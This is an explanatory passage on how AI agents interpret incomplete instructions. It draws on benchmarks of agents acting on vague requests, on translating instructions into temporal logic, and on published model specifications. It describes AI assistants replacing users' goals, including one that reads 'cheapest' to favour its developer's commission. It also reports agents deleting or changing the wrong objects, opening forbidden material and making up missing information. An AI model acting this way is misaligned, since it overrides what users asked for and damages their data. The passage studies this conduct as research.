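The shopping assistant does badly. Fruit isn't an admissible reading of "chocolate cake". The woman's words have some influence, because the assistant would have bought wholemeal bread if she had asked for bread. It also responds to evidence about her, since a better blood test would have got her the cake, but the blood test is evidence about what is good for her rather than what she meant. The assistant ignores evidence about what she meant. It sends fruit even if a message in her inbox says that the cake is for her nephew's birthday,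 and it sends more fruit when she complains.

Bias is harder to detect in a travel assistant whose developer earns a commission from an airline with low fares and high baggage charges. A user who has mentioned her suitcase asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The airline charges £40 for the seat and £45 for the suitcase, while a competitor charges £70 for both. "Cheapest" could mean the lowest fare or the lowest total, and the assistant always uses the lowest fare because that reading favours the airline. It still follows clear instructions, booking Porto for users who ask for Porto and switching to the lowest total if she tells it to.

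| Case | Admissible reading? | Changes with the words? | Changes with evidence about what she meant? | Yields to correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper and varnish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shopping assistant | No | Partly | No | No |
| Travel assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The travel assistant passes three of the tests and still replaces the user's goal, because it chose its reading of her request based on the commission, without regard to her suitcase. She could easily correct this if she noticed it. If she had no luggage, the same booking would have been what she wanted, but only by luck. A commission doesn't always lead to replacement. If two flights cost the same, leave at the same time and suit her equally well, the choice between them is delegated, and the assistant can book whichever pays its developer more without changing her goal.

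A system can also pass all four tests and be wrong. If the varnish was for a chair, the helper who removed the flowers pursued a goal that the speaker didn't have. The result was unfaithful, but the helper filled in the goal as well as the evidence allowed. Being able to correct the helper is useful in that situation, but much less useful when an assistant has already deleted someone's photographs.

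We can't tell from one booking whether the assistant that booked the £70 taxi replaced the traveller's goal. The taxi is an admissible way to get her to the airport by six, so we have to look at how the assistant would have acted on other evidence. This is easier to test with a language model than with a person, because a researcher can rerun the model on the same request with one message in its context changed. If the changed message has the traveller telling a friend that she is short of money until Friday, and the assistant still books the taxi without asking her, her budget had no influence on the goal it pursued.

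## What AI agents do with incomplete instructions

Researchers have studied how agents handle incomplete instructions by taking a task that agents can usually do, removing part of its description or making it vaguer, and rerunning the agents with nothing else changed. They then score how often the agents achieve the original goal. Whether a failure is the agent's fault depends on what it could have worked out from the remaining description.

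### Removing the goal, the context or the rules

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as counting the lines in a file and setting permissions on a shared directory, and wrote each in seven versions. One version gives all the necessary information. Each of the others omits the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (such as which records the agent may not open), or makes one of them ambiguous. In the line-counting task, the agent receives a request for "a suitable summary" of the file when the goal is ambiguous. When the goal is missing, the agent learns where the file is but not what to do with it.

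The study paired each of five models with each of four harnesses and ran each pair three times on every version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A run counts as a success only if the agent finishes the original task and keeps to its original constraints.

| Version | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
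| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

In the last row, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks and no run succeeded, but the scoring still included constraints that nobody had told the agents about. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full version forbids opening a "validation packet", and the tool that opens it comes with a warning that it exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints drops both the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that then opens the packet has acted on an admissible reading of its instructions but still fails. This result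 therefore shows that agents don't reconstruct a ban once the researchers have removed both the ban and the reasons for it, and a new employee might not do so either.

The low scores for missing goals are also partly due to the study's design. Agents could ask for information, but nobody replied, so a run that stopped to ask normally counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of replies by giving each run that asked a question the average score of the same model and harness on the full version. This raises success with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, so the lack of replies may explain up to 24 of the 64 percentage points lost. With an ambiguous goal, it explains at most about 7 of the 52 points lost, because agents seldom asked.

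Results also varied between runs of the same task, and success on an ambiguous task often depended on what the agent happened to do in that run. With full information, a model and harness succeeded in at least one of three runs on 85.0% of tasks and in all three on 67.0%. With an ambiguous goal, those figures fell to 39.7% and 10.8%.

The results also varied with the harness. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised average success on the six incomplete versions by 8.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and lowered it by 8.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. So how a system interprets an incomplete instruction depends on the combination of model and harness, and a test of a model in one harness may not predict what it does in another.

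### Acting on the wrong object

A wrong guess about a file summary wastes a few minutes, but a wrong guess about which database to delete can close a business. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 kinds of software maintenance job, such as deleting stale branches of a project or rolling back a release. They based each one on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, varies the instruction along three axes:

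- how clearly it states the action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the object to act on (four levels)
- whether the action affects something contained or something shared, such as a live production system (two levels).

Each job had 32 versions, for 2,208 prompts in all. The simulated environment and the correct action stayed the same throughout, and the agents could act without approval. A program compared the environment before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the job required.

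According to the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one of these boundaries, depending on the system. The body of the paper instead gives this range as a share of the runs in which the agent acted, and the detailed results show that this is correct. For example, Claude Code running Haiku 4.5 crossed a boundary in 27.0% of all runs and did the job safely in 21.4%, so it acted in 48.4%, and 27.0 is 55.8% of 48.4. As a share of all scored runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, which is still a lot of damage but fewer than half of the runs for every system.

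Agents went wrong mostly when the instruction did not clearly identify the object. When it named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe. At the vaguest level, where a phrase such as "the old one" could fit several objects, only 8.6% were safe and 75.1% changed the wrong object. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%.

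Nobody can reliably pick out "the old one" from several old ones, so an agent that acts on the phrase will often be wrong. The more informative result is that the agents still acted in about 60% of runs at the vaguest level, compared with about 71% when the object was unique. The systems differed widely. OpenCode running DeepSeek V4 acted in 83.0% of all runs, while the two systems running Haiku acted in just under half. Four of the five systems ran small models, Haiku 4.5 or Codex-5.1-mini, and larger models may be more careful.

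### Requirements that nobody stated

Models also fill gaps in instructions that look complete. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied the standing prompts that developers write for applications. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements each for giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers checked the output against all 20. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

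In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather.

This help was unreliable. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model with a later version from the same family, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that is easy to skim. Accuracy on a requirement also varied more than twice as much between prompts when the prompts didn't state it. From these results, Yang and colleagues conclude that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to get worse when the model or prompt changes.

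The effect of model updates suggests that the model had been supplying part of the goal. If the provider updates the model and the developer leaves the prompt alone, the instruction *u* and the context *c* stay the same, so if the text stops being easy to skim, the difference must come from the model. This can't be entirely because the new model is worse at achieving the same goal, since performance on stated requirements declined only about half as often as performance on unstated ones.

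A stable default doesn't show that the prompt fixed the goal, because successive versions of a model may have learned the same habit from similar training. Supplying part of a goal also isn't the same as replacing it. A habit that reflects what most users like is weak evidence of what a particular user wants. Developers may also have meant to leave some of the requirements to the model. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three people thought it important, so many developers might not mind which option the model chose.

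Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Yang and colleagues therefore built a program that searches for the best subset of requirements to state, which shortened Llama's prompts by 41% to 45% and raised accuracy slightly. The shorter prompts work because the model meets the omitted requirements by default, so developers have to test the prompts again after every model update.

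### When a question is worth asking

A user with two old drafts in a folder says "delete the old one". The agent thinks there is a 75% chance that she means the March draft and a 25% chance that she means the May one. Deleting the right draft is worth 10 to her. Deleting the wrong one is worth −20, because she has no backup. A question costs 1 in delay and interruption. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, the expected value is

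0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 2.5.

If it asks, it will delete the right draft, which gives

10 − 1 = 9.

So the agent should ask. Now suppose the folder keeps deleted files for a month. A wrong deletion is then only a nuisance, and the outcome is still worth 8. Acting gives

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5,

which beats asking. The agent is exactly as unsure what she meant as before, but a mistake has become cheap.

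In general, let *p* be the probability of the likelier reading, *R* the value of acting on the right reading, *W* the value of acting on the wrong one and *k* the cost of a question. Asking is better when

(1 − *p*)(*R* − *W*) > *k*.

The left side is 7.5 without a backup and 0.5 with one. In a delegated choice, *R* and *W* are equal, so asking a question gains nothing, however uncertain the agent is. If nobody is there to answer, the agent must either act or stop. If stopping is worth 0 and there is no backup, acting is better only when *p* is above 2/3.

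The calculation depends on how accurate the agent's probabilities are. Suppose the agent hardly considers the May draft and puts the chance that the instruction means the March draft at 98%. The left side of the formula is then 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, so the agent deletes the March draft without asking and expects to score 9.4. If the true chance is 75%, it will score 2.5 on average. An agent can therefore weigh the possible scores correctly and still fail to ask, because it hasn't noticed that the instruction has another reading.

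### How often agents ask, and what they gain

By this reasoning, an agent should ask more often when a mistake would do more harm. The systems that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as often when the action affected something shared or live (64.0% of runs) as when it affected something contained (65.5%). Claude Code with Haiku asked somewhat more often in the riskier case, in 47.1% of runs compared with 42.0%.

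How often an agent asks depends on the model and the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option, though they did not test this. DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7% of runs.

Huang and colleagues found that agents asked questions more or less often depending on what information was missing. The estimated gains in this table again assume that a reply would have made the run as successful as one with full information.

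| Version | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated gain in success if someone had replied |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

Agents asked most about missing goals and least about missing constraints, probably because a request with no goal is obviously incomplete, while one that omits a ban looks like any other request. Better questions would therefore do little to uncover unstated rules unless agents also routinely checked what they were allowed to access or change. The user can solve the problem with less effort by stating the rule.

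In two other studies, the agents did get replies, from a language model playing the user. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks. The simulated user answered only questions about the deleted details. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged over the models tested.

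| Type of task | Full instruction | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Repairing code | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Letting agents ask questions recovered some of the loss, but not as much as perfect replies to every necessary question would have. The models differed widely. On the code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, which raised its success from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11%, and its success stayed at 79%. GPT-5.2 also asked too many questions. On the online-tool tasks, a language model that reviewed them found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any.

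Deleting a detail from an instruction doesn't always leave a gap that the agent should ask about. One office task is to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue. Without the colour, the task is only to change the cells' background colour. A competent reader could take that as permission to choose any sensible colour, but the agent is still scored against the original task. Pu and colleagues removed incomplete tasks that had become valid new ones, but only where every attempt reached the same answer. If attempts used different colours, this task would not meet that condition.

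They also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would ask less on the online-tool tasks if the user seemed busy. In 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when its prompt said that the user was waiting to answer and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive. The gain from asking, measured in partial credit, fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. The model also asked more about essential details. So at least one model adjusts its questions to how much they would bother the user and how useful the answers would be, whereas the systems in the maintenance study barely adjusted to how much harm a mistake could do. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompts about the user also said when to ask, while the maintenance agents had to infer the danger.

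*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, each requiring information that only the user has. The agent may have to find out which of two notes to attach, what to do about an email address that doesn't exist, or whether to still buy an item after its price has risen. The best system, based on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks.

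The researchers then varied what GPT-5.5 could learn from the user. It succeeded on 41.8% of tasks in the normal setting, 78.1% when its prompt already contained the user's answers, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. The 41.8% score is slightly stricter because it also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question. GPT-5.5 could evidently do most of these tasks, and its main difficulty was getting and using the missing information.

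Agents asked all the necessary questions in the runs that succeeded, but only 37% to 40% of them in the runs that failed. This doesn't prove that the missing questions caused the failures, since an agent that goes wrong early may never reach the point where it needs to ask. Chen and colleagues did find some failures that were clearly connected to unasked questions, in which agents either never noticed the problem or noticed it and made up the missing information. An agent that never noticed has only made a mistake, but one that noticed and carried on anyway would do badly on the evidence test for goal replacement, because it had recognized that it didn't know what the user wanted.

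### Misreading an instruction and disregarding it

An agent can also interpret an instruction correctly and not follow it. Suppose a user writes "Don't open the payroll folder", and the agent opens it. Clearer wording would have helped if the agent misidentified the folder she meant. But if it identified the right folder and disregarded the instruction, locking the folder would have been better.

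In Huang and colleagues' study, agents kept to the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete, but the same systems did so in only 46.6% of runs when the constraints were ambiguous. Since the agents nearly always followed the clear rules, most of the extra violations probably happened because they didn't know what the ambiguous rules covered. This is the best evidence on the question in these studies, but the clear rules were easy to follow. In the scheduling task, for example, the tool descriptions said that the forbidden material wasn't needed. The 98.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave when following a rule would keep them from finishing a task.

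Ji and colleagues' program detects that an agent crossed a boundary but not why. Even when the instruction named a unique object, the agent did more than the job required in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted. Some of those instructions were vague about the action, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents ignored a clear limit. In the other two studies of agents, an agent that fails after the user has replied may have misunderstood the answer, ignored it or made a mistake in the work.

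Yang and colleagues' results show that a model can disregard an instruction without deciding to. If it follows an instruction given alone but neglects it among 18 others, the most likely explanation is that it can't keep track of so many at once, rather than that it misread the instruction. Similarly, some of the agents that Chen and colleagues studied forgot parts of the original task after the user answered a question.

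A better test would use a rule with only one admissible reading and have the agent restate it before starting work. The researchers would then vary how much easier the task becomes if the agent breaks the rule. If the agent always restates the rule correctly but breaks it more often when doing so helps more, neither misreading nor forgetting would explain the violations well.

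## Translating instructions into formal goals

It is hard to write an English rule that can reasonably be read only one way, but every well-formed rule in logic has exactly one reading. A system could therefore translate each instruction into a formula before acting, so that people could write in English and a planner could work from the exact symbols Dijkstra wanted, without interpreting the sentence again. But the system would still have to choose the formula using only the sentence and its context.

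### From a sentence to a formula

Robot engineers often translate instructions into linear temporal logic, the language that could express the lamp owner's wish for a different colour in each room. Besides "at the next step", it has three operators that resemble ordinary words:

- F *p* ("eventually *p*") is true if *p* holds now or at some later step.
- G *p* ("always *p*") is true if *p* holds now and at every later step.
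- *p* U *q* ("*p* until *q*") is true if *q* holds at some step and *p* holds at every step before it.

Suppose a user tells a robot, "First go to the kitchen, then go to the hall and stay there." Staying in the hall is G hall. The robot doesn't have to be there yet, so going to the hall and staying there is F G hall. This has to follow a visit to the kitchen, which gives

F(kitchen ∧ F G hall).

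This formula would be the same if the user had left out the word "first". If "first" means that the robot may not enter the hall before the kitchen, the translation needs another condition:

(¬hall U kitchen) ∧ F(kitchen ∧ F G hall).

Suppose the robot starts in the hall, goes to the kitchen, then returns to the hall and stays. This run satisfies the first formula but not the second. In an ordinary house the user probably wouldn't mind. If the kitchen were a washroom and the hall an operating theatre, the order would be the reason for the instruction. The logic makes the difference between the two goals exact, but doesn't show which one the user meant.

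A formula's exact meaning also depends on the version of the logic. F G hall requires the robot to eventually stay in the hall forever if runs are infinite, but only to be in the hall at the last step if runs are finite.

### Committing to one formula

Most translators return a single formula. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, built one around language models small enough for a company to run on its own computers. They give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean a grant at the same step, at the next step or at any later step:

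G(request → grant)

G(request → ○ grant)

G(request → ○ F grant)

Their software checks that each formula is grammatical and that a set of formulas contains no contradictions. Any of these three would pass, so the checks can't catch a wrong choice among them. Without the software's help, one of the models wrote a grammatical formula for 95.7% of 70 test requirements, but the expected formula for only 68.5%.

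The expected formula comes from a benchmark, which normally pairs each sentence with one correct answer. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, examined four such benchmarks and removed up to 48.43% of the entries before testing their own translator. Ambiguity was only one of the reasons. Their percentages imply a total of 318 entries, which gives this breakdown:

| Reason for removal | Entries | Share of all entries |
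|---|---|---|
| The same entry was in the training and test data | 76 | 23.9% |
| The timing was ambiguous | 60 | 18.9% |
| The formula was wrong, trivial or unsuitable for finite runs | 18 | 5.7% |

They also edited seven of the remaining 164 entries (4.27%) because a word such as "there" could refer to either of two places. The two kinds of ambiguity together affected 67 entries, or about 21%.

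The timing was ambiguous mostly because words like "first" can be read more or less strictly. The benchmarks' formulas consistently left out the stricter meaning. Saha and colleagues appeal to Grice's maxim of Quantity to argue that someone who writes "first" probably means something by it. If they are right, many of these entries had the wrong formula rather than one of two acceptable ones. The researchers removed the entries instead of correcting them, because a sentence could contain several such choices and they didn't want to add their own biases.

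With these entries removed, the accuracy of their translator on one benchmark rose from 75.8% to 100%, and that of ordinary prompting with five examples rose from 76.5% to 97.4%. Current models seem to make few mistakes in the logic on short, simple sentences, and most of the apparent errors on this benchmark were disagreements about what the sentence meant.

NeuroSTAR handles disagreement between formulas by finding runs that some of them allow and others forbid. Language models first propose four formulas. Once the system has found runs that separate them, other language model calls judge whether each run fits the sentence, and the proposers revise their formulas until they largely agree. For the kitchen instruction, this method could find the run that starts in the hall, but a model would then decide whether that run is acceptable, even though the user could have answered that question.

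### Keeping several formulas

Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, keep the alternatives. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities to the operators above. Their main example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", where the letters stand for regions on a map. The robot may have to avoid A only on the way to C, or in either case:

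F₍₀,₁₀₎ B ∨ (F₍₀,₁₀₎ C ∧ G₍₀,₁₀₎ ¬A)

F₍₀,₁₀₎ (B ∨ C) ∧ G₍₀,₁₀₎ ¬A

The subscripts give the time limits in seconds. A robot that drives through A and reaches B after eight seconds satisfies only the first formula.

A parser first produces and scores up to 40 grammatical analyses of the sentence, which differ in the phrases that "while" joins. The software then builds a formula from each analysis with fixed templates, so that "reach" becomes F, "avoid" becomes G with a negation, and "while" becomes "and". Finally, it merges equivalent formulas and adds up their scores. Here the first formula gets 0.68 and the second 0.32.

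In a test on 12 sentences, the method recovered every reading the researchers had identified by hand and returned a single formula for each of the seven unambiguous ones. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to list the readings of the other five, it found 11 of the 14. The test is small, and the researchers chose sentences of the kinds their templates cover.

The scores reflect which readings the parser tends to produce, rather than what the user is likely to want. When the robot has to reach B and then C "while avoiding A", the parser gives a score of 0.99 to a reading that requires the robot to avoid A only after reaching B. To the parser, A is only a letter. If A is a wet floor, the user almost certainly wants the robot to avoid it on the way to B too. A system that treated 0.99 as the probability that the user meant the parser's reading would have no reason to ask.

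Keeping both formulas can be useful even without good scores. In the example with B or C, any run that satisfies the second formula also satisfies the first, so a robot that avoids A throughout complies with both. Similarly, the foreman's worker could satisfy every reading by inspecting the valve and the pump before noon.

### Asking the user

In 2023 Cosler and colleagues introduced nl2spec, which let the user correct a translation piece by piece. Andresel and colleagues say it breaks a requirement into small subformulas so that the user can resolve ambiguities one at a time. For the kitchen instruction, a system like this could show "stay there" paired with G hall. A user who noticed that nothing was paired with "first" could add the missing condition.

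In *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the system asks the user questions instead. It first looks for missing information, such as a time limit or a number, and asks about it until it finds no more gaps. It then checks for ambiguity by generating several formulas, translating them back into English and asking about the differences.

In their worked example, a requirement covers the period from 10 to 150 seconds. If signal *x*₁ exceeds 0.2, signal *x*₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks for the size of the decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says that they begin when *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

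F₍₁₀,₁₅₀₎ (*x*₁ > 0.2) → G₍₀,₃₀₎ (*x*₂ < 0.5).

The system asked sensible questions, but its formula doesn't appear to match the answers. Suppose *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds. The user wants *x*₂ to decrease between 100 and 130 seconds, but the formula constrains it between 0 and 30 seconds, because both intervals count from the start of the run. The formula also requires *x*₂ to be below 0.5, whereas the user may have meant a drop of 0.5.

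Fang and colleagues report that ClarifySTL clarified 93.8% of defective requirements, as judged by human evaluators, and beat the previous best system by 13.92% and 12.57% on two benchmarks. The benchmark comparison uses formula accuracy, the share of symbols that match the reference formula position by position. Replacing "always" with "eventually" changes only one symbol, so a formula can score highly and still set a very different goal.

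### Withholding a doubtful formula

A translation system can also withhold a doubtful formula. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, add a filter that does this. They translate the formula back into English and have a language model compare that English with the original instruction. They also run the translator five times and measure how often it gives equivalent formulas. They average the two results into a suspicion score, and the filter withholds any formula that scores above a threshold. They set the threshold using instructions with reference formulas.

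The user chooses a limit α, and the method guarantees that, on average,

*P*(accepted and wrong) ≤ α.

This is a share of all instructions, including those for which the filter withheld the formula. It doesn't limit the error rate among accepted formulas to α, because

*P*(wrong | accepted) = *P*(accepted and wrong) / *P*(accepted).

In one test with signal temporal logic, α was 0.10 and the filter accepted 34.7% of the formulas, so the guarantee would still hold if about 29% of the accepted formulas (0.10/0.347) were wrong. But with another translator, the filter withheld about 23% of formulas for the hardest instructions about spatial relations and reduced the share that were both accepted and wrong from 30.9% to 8.8%.

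The guarantee also requires new instructions to come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold on instructions of one difficulty and tested it on another, the share of accepted errors rose to between 10.9% and 15.1%, above the 10% limit. Screening for unusual instructions first brought the share back below the limit in four of the six cases.

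A more basic limitation is that a translation counts as "wrong" if it is not equivalent to the benchmark's formula. In the data, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator can be right every time on these. In one example, the instruction is that if one condition holds then so does another, and that "this scenario" must always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units. The translator applied the time limits to the whole if–then statement, while the reference applies them only to the second condition. Either seems a fair reading of the English. The filter withheld the formula, which was sensible whichever reading the instruction's author meant. But where the benchmark has picked one of two admissible readings, the filter's guarantee covers only agreement with the benchmark, not with the user.

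Agreement among repeated translations is again weak evidence that an instruction has one definite meaning. In the signal temporal logic tests, 37.5% of the formulas were wrong even when the translator's samples all agreed.

### Checking a formula by what it entails

A formula can be useful without matching the user's meaning exactly, provided it errs in the right direction. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, say that the right direction depends on how the formula will be used. If a system will enforce the formula, it should be sufficient, meaning that anything that satisfies the formula also satisfies the intended rule. If someone will rely on the formula, it should be necessary, meaning that anything that satisfies the intended rule also satisfies the formula.

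Their example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes four formulas:

- Every request uses certificates on both sides and a signed payment token.
- Every request uses certificates on both sides and comes from an approved address.
- Every request uses certificates on both sides.
- Every request includes some valid credential.

A program called a solver works out which formulas entail which. Here each of the first two entails the third, which entails the fourth. The system then looks for the weakest formula that is still sufficient. Suppose it has accepted a formula *u* and is considering a weaker one, *v*. The only cases that *v* newly allows are those in

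*v* ∧ ¬*u*,

so the system needs to check only whether these cases satisfy the rule. If the context requires two independent layers of security, the first two formulas are sufficient. Dropping the token or the approved address leaves only one layer, so the system stops there.

A similar search in the other direction looks for the strongest necessary formula. In the example it returns the third, which requires certificates on both sides. The cases between the sufficient and necessary formulas remain open. In these cases, every request uses certificates but the service meets neither of the additional requirements. The system can then ask the user whether some other second layer would do.

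The solver can't compare a formula with an English sentence, so a language model has to do those checks. The example shows how this can go wrong. A signed token and an approved address would seem to provide two layers without any certificates, so the rule doesn't obviously guarantee the third formula, and someone who relied on it could be mistaken. Acar and Goldweber prove that the method is safe if the model never accepts a check that fails, but they acknowledge that "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence."

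On 20 cloud computing rules that experts reviewed, every formula the method chose to enforce was sufficient, while choosing the most common formula gave an insufficient one in 25% of cases. When Acar and Goldweber kept the same language model but asked it about each whole formula separately, 25% of the choices were again insufficient, and in another 30% of cases the model rejected every candidate. Asking smaller questions therefore seems to help. They confirmed three insufficient formulas in a further 152 cases, but inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

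These rules don't involve time, but the same idea applies to the robot. Enforcing "avoid A throughout" is safe under both readings of the instruction. However, safety in this sense can prevent the robot from completing its task. A formula that no run can satisfy is also sufficient, and a robot that adopted it as a goal would never reach B or C.

### "Tidy" and "safe distance"

Even with the right logical structure, a formula is only as definite as its basic terms, as with `near(flat, office)`. Suppose a user tells a robot to tidy the room, and a translator returns

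F tidy.

"Tidy the room" could mean clearing the floor or putting everything back where it was last week. Translating the instruction into the predicate "the room is tidy" doesn't settle which is meant. If a vision model is used to check whether the predicate is true, the model's training determines what counts as tidy, and so part of what the instruction means.

Numbers make this harder to notice. "Keep a safe distance from people" might become

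G(*d* − 1 > 0),

where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person. Signal temporal logic can also measure how comfortably a run satisfies such a formula, by taking the smallest value of *d* − 1. If the robot never comes closer than 1.2 metres, the margin is 0.2. But if it is carrying boiling water and the user would want 2 metres, it has missed the real requirement by 0.8 metres. The calculation is exact, and the error lies in the 1.

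The same problem arose when Saha and colleagues translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving law. A language model had first drawn up a list of 352 predicates for the translator to use. One section describes several kinds of aggressive driving, including speeding and following too closely. The translation was

G ¬aggressive_driving,

which leaves a car's designer to work out what aggressive driving is. The researchers consider such gaps in the list of predicates the main limitation of their results on the law.

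Another section requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit. The formula translates this as "eventually", so a driver who ignores an ambulance and pulls over an hour later would satisfy it. Saha and colleagues tested each formula by taking one run that it forbids and judging whether the law forbids that run too. Of 106 formulas, 89 passed. But this test can't detect a formula that allows too much, and they call it only a necessary condition for correctness.

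### Whether the user can confirm the formula

They used example runs because comparing long formulas with the text of the law was difficult and slow, even for researchers who work with temporal logic. Most users would find it harder, and their approval is hardly evidence that a formula is right if they can't read it.

Translating the formula back into English helps only if the comparison with the original instruction is reliable. In Wang and colleagues' tests with signal temporal logic, a language model that compared the two English versions gave the wrong formula a higher suspicion score than the right one about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For spatial instructions, the figure was 87%. Users might do better than a model because they know what they meant, but the new English sentence can be ambiguous too.

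Users can judge example runs more easily than they can read formulas. Anyone can say whether the robot may pass through the hall on its way to the kitchen, and the answer shows which of the two formulas matches what they meant. A few examples can't cover every case, but software can choose the ones for which the candidate formulas give different results.

A formula is usually worth having even if it is sometimes wrong, because it makes the chosen reading repeatable and open to inspection. A system that acts directly on the sentence may leave no record of how it interpreted "first". With a formula, an engineer can find the misreading before the robot moves, and a program can check for contradictions or compare the formula with alternatives.

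Repeatability is a more limited benefit. The formula always gives the same verdict on the same run, but a translator may produce a different formula from the same sentence tomorrow, so the system has to store the one the user approved. The stored formula may then be wrong for a new setting. A user who let the robot cross the hall at home may later give the same instruction in a hospital, where the old formula would send the robot through the operating theatre before it had washed.

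## Written rules for interpreting instructions

A stored formula records how a system interpreted one instruction. Companies that make language models also write rules that apply to everyone's instructions, and train their models to follow them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Both cover far more than how to interpret requests, but each includes guidance on what a model should do when a user's words leave something open.

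### What the two documents ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks models to respect the letter and the spirit of instructions by doing what the user says and reasonably addressing what the user implies, without overstepping. This is meant to prevent misunderstandings such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to read instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. For example, someone who asks for a translation of a letter presumably wants the names left alone and doesn't want the argument improved.

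OpenAI's 2025 guidance on when to ask resembles the calculation about the two old drafts. The model weighs the harm from a wrong assumption against the burden of a question, and in an ordinary chat it should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. The rules for agents are stricter. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision of September 2025 allowed an agent to act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including permitted actions, subgoals and costs. Under that rule, an assistant may book the £70 taxi only if the traveller has implicitly agreed to spend that much. Askell and colleagues point out that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task. They want Claude to look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse, and to take special care before doing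 anything destructive.

The documents differ most on conflicts between instructions. OpenAI ranks them in five levels:

1. Root: rules that nobody can override in a conversation
2. System: further rules set by OpenAI
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application
4. User: instructions from the person using it
5. Guideline: defaults that the context alone can override.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when two instructions conflict, the model follows the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. Anthropic uses a similar order, with the company first, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users. This is not a strict ranking. For example, a business can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against them.

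Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons rather than lay down rules, because it worries that a model will apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. It accepts that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it uses a few for especially dangerous behaviour.

OpenAI has since moved somewhat in the same direction. An October 2026 revision organizes the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, according to the company's summary, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

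### "Make the failing tests pass"

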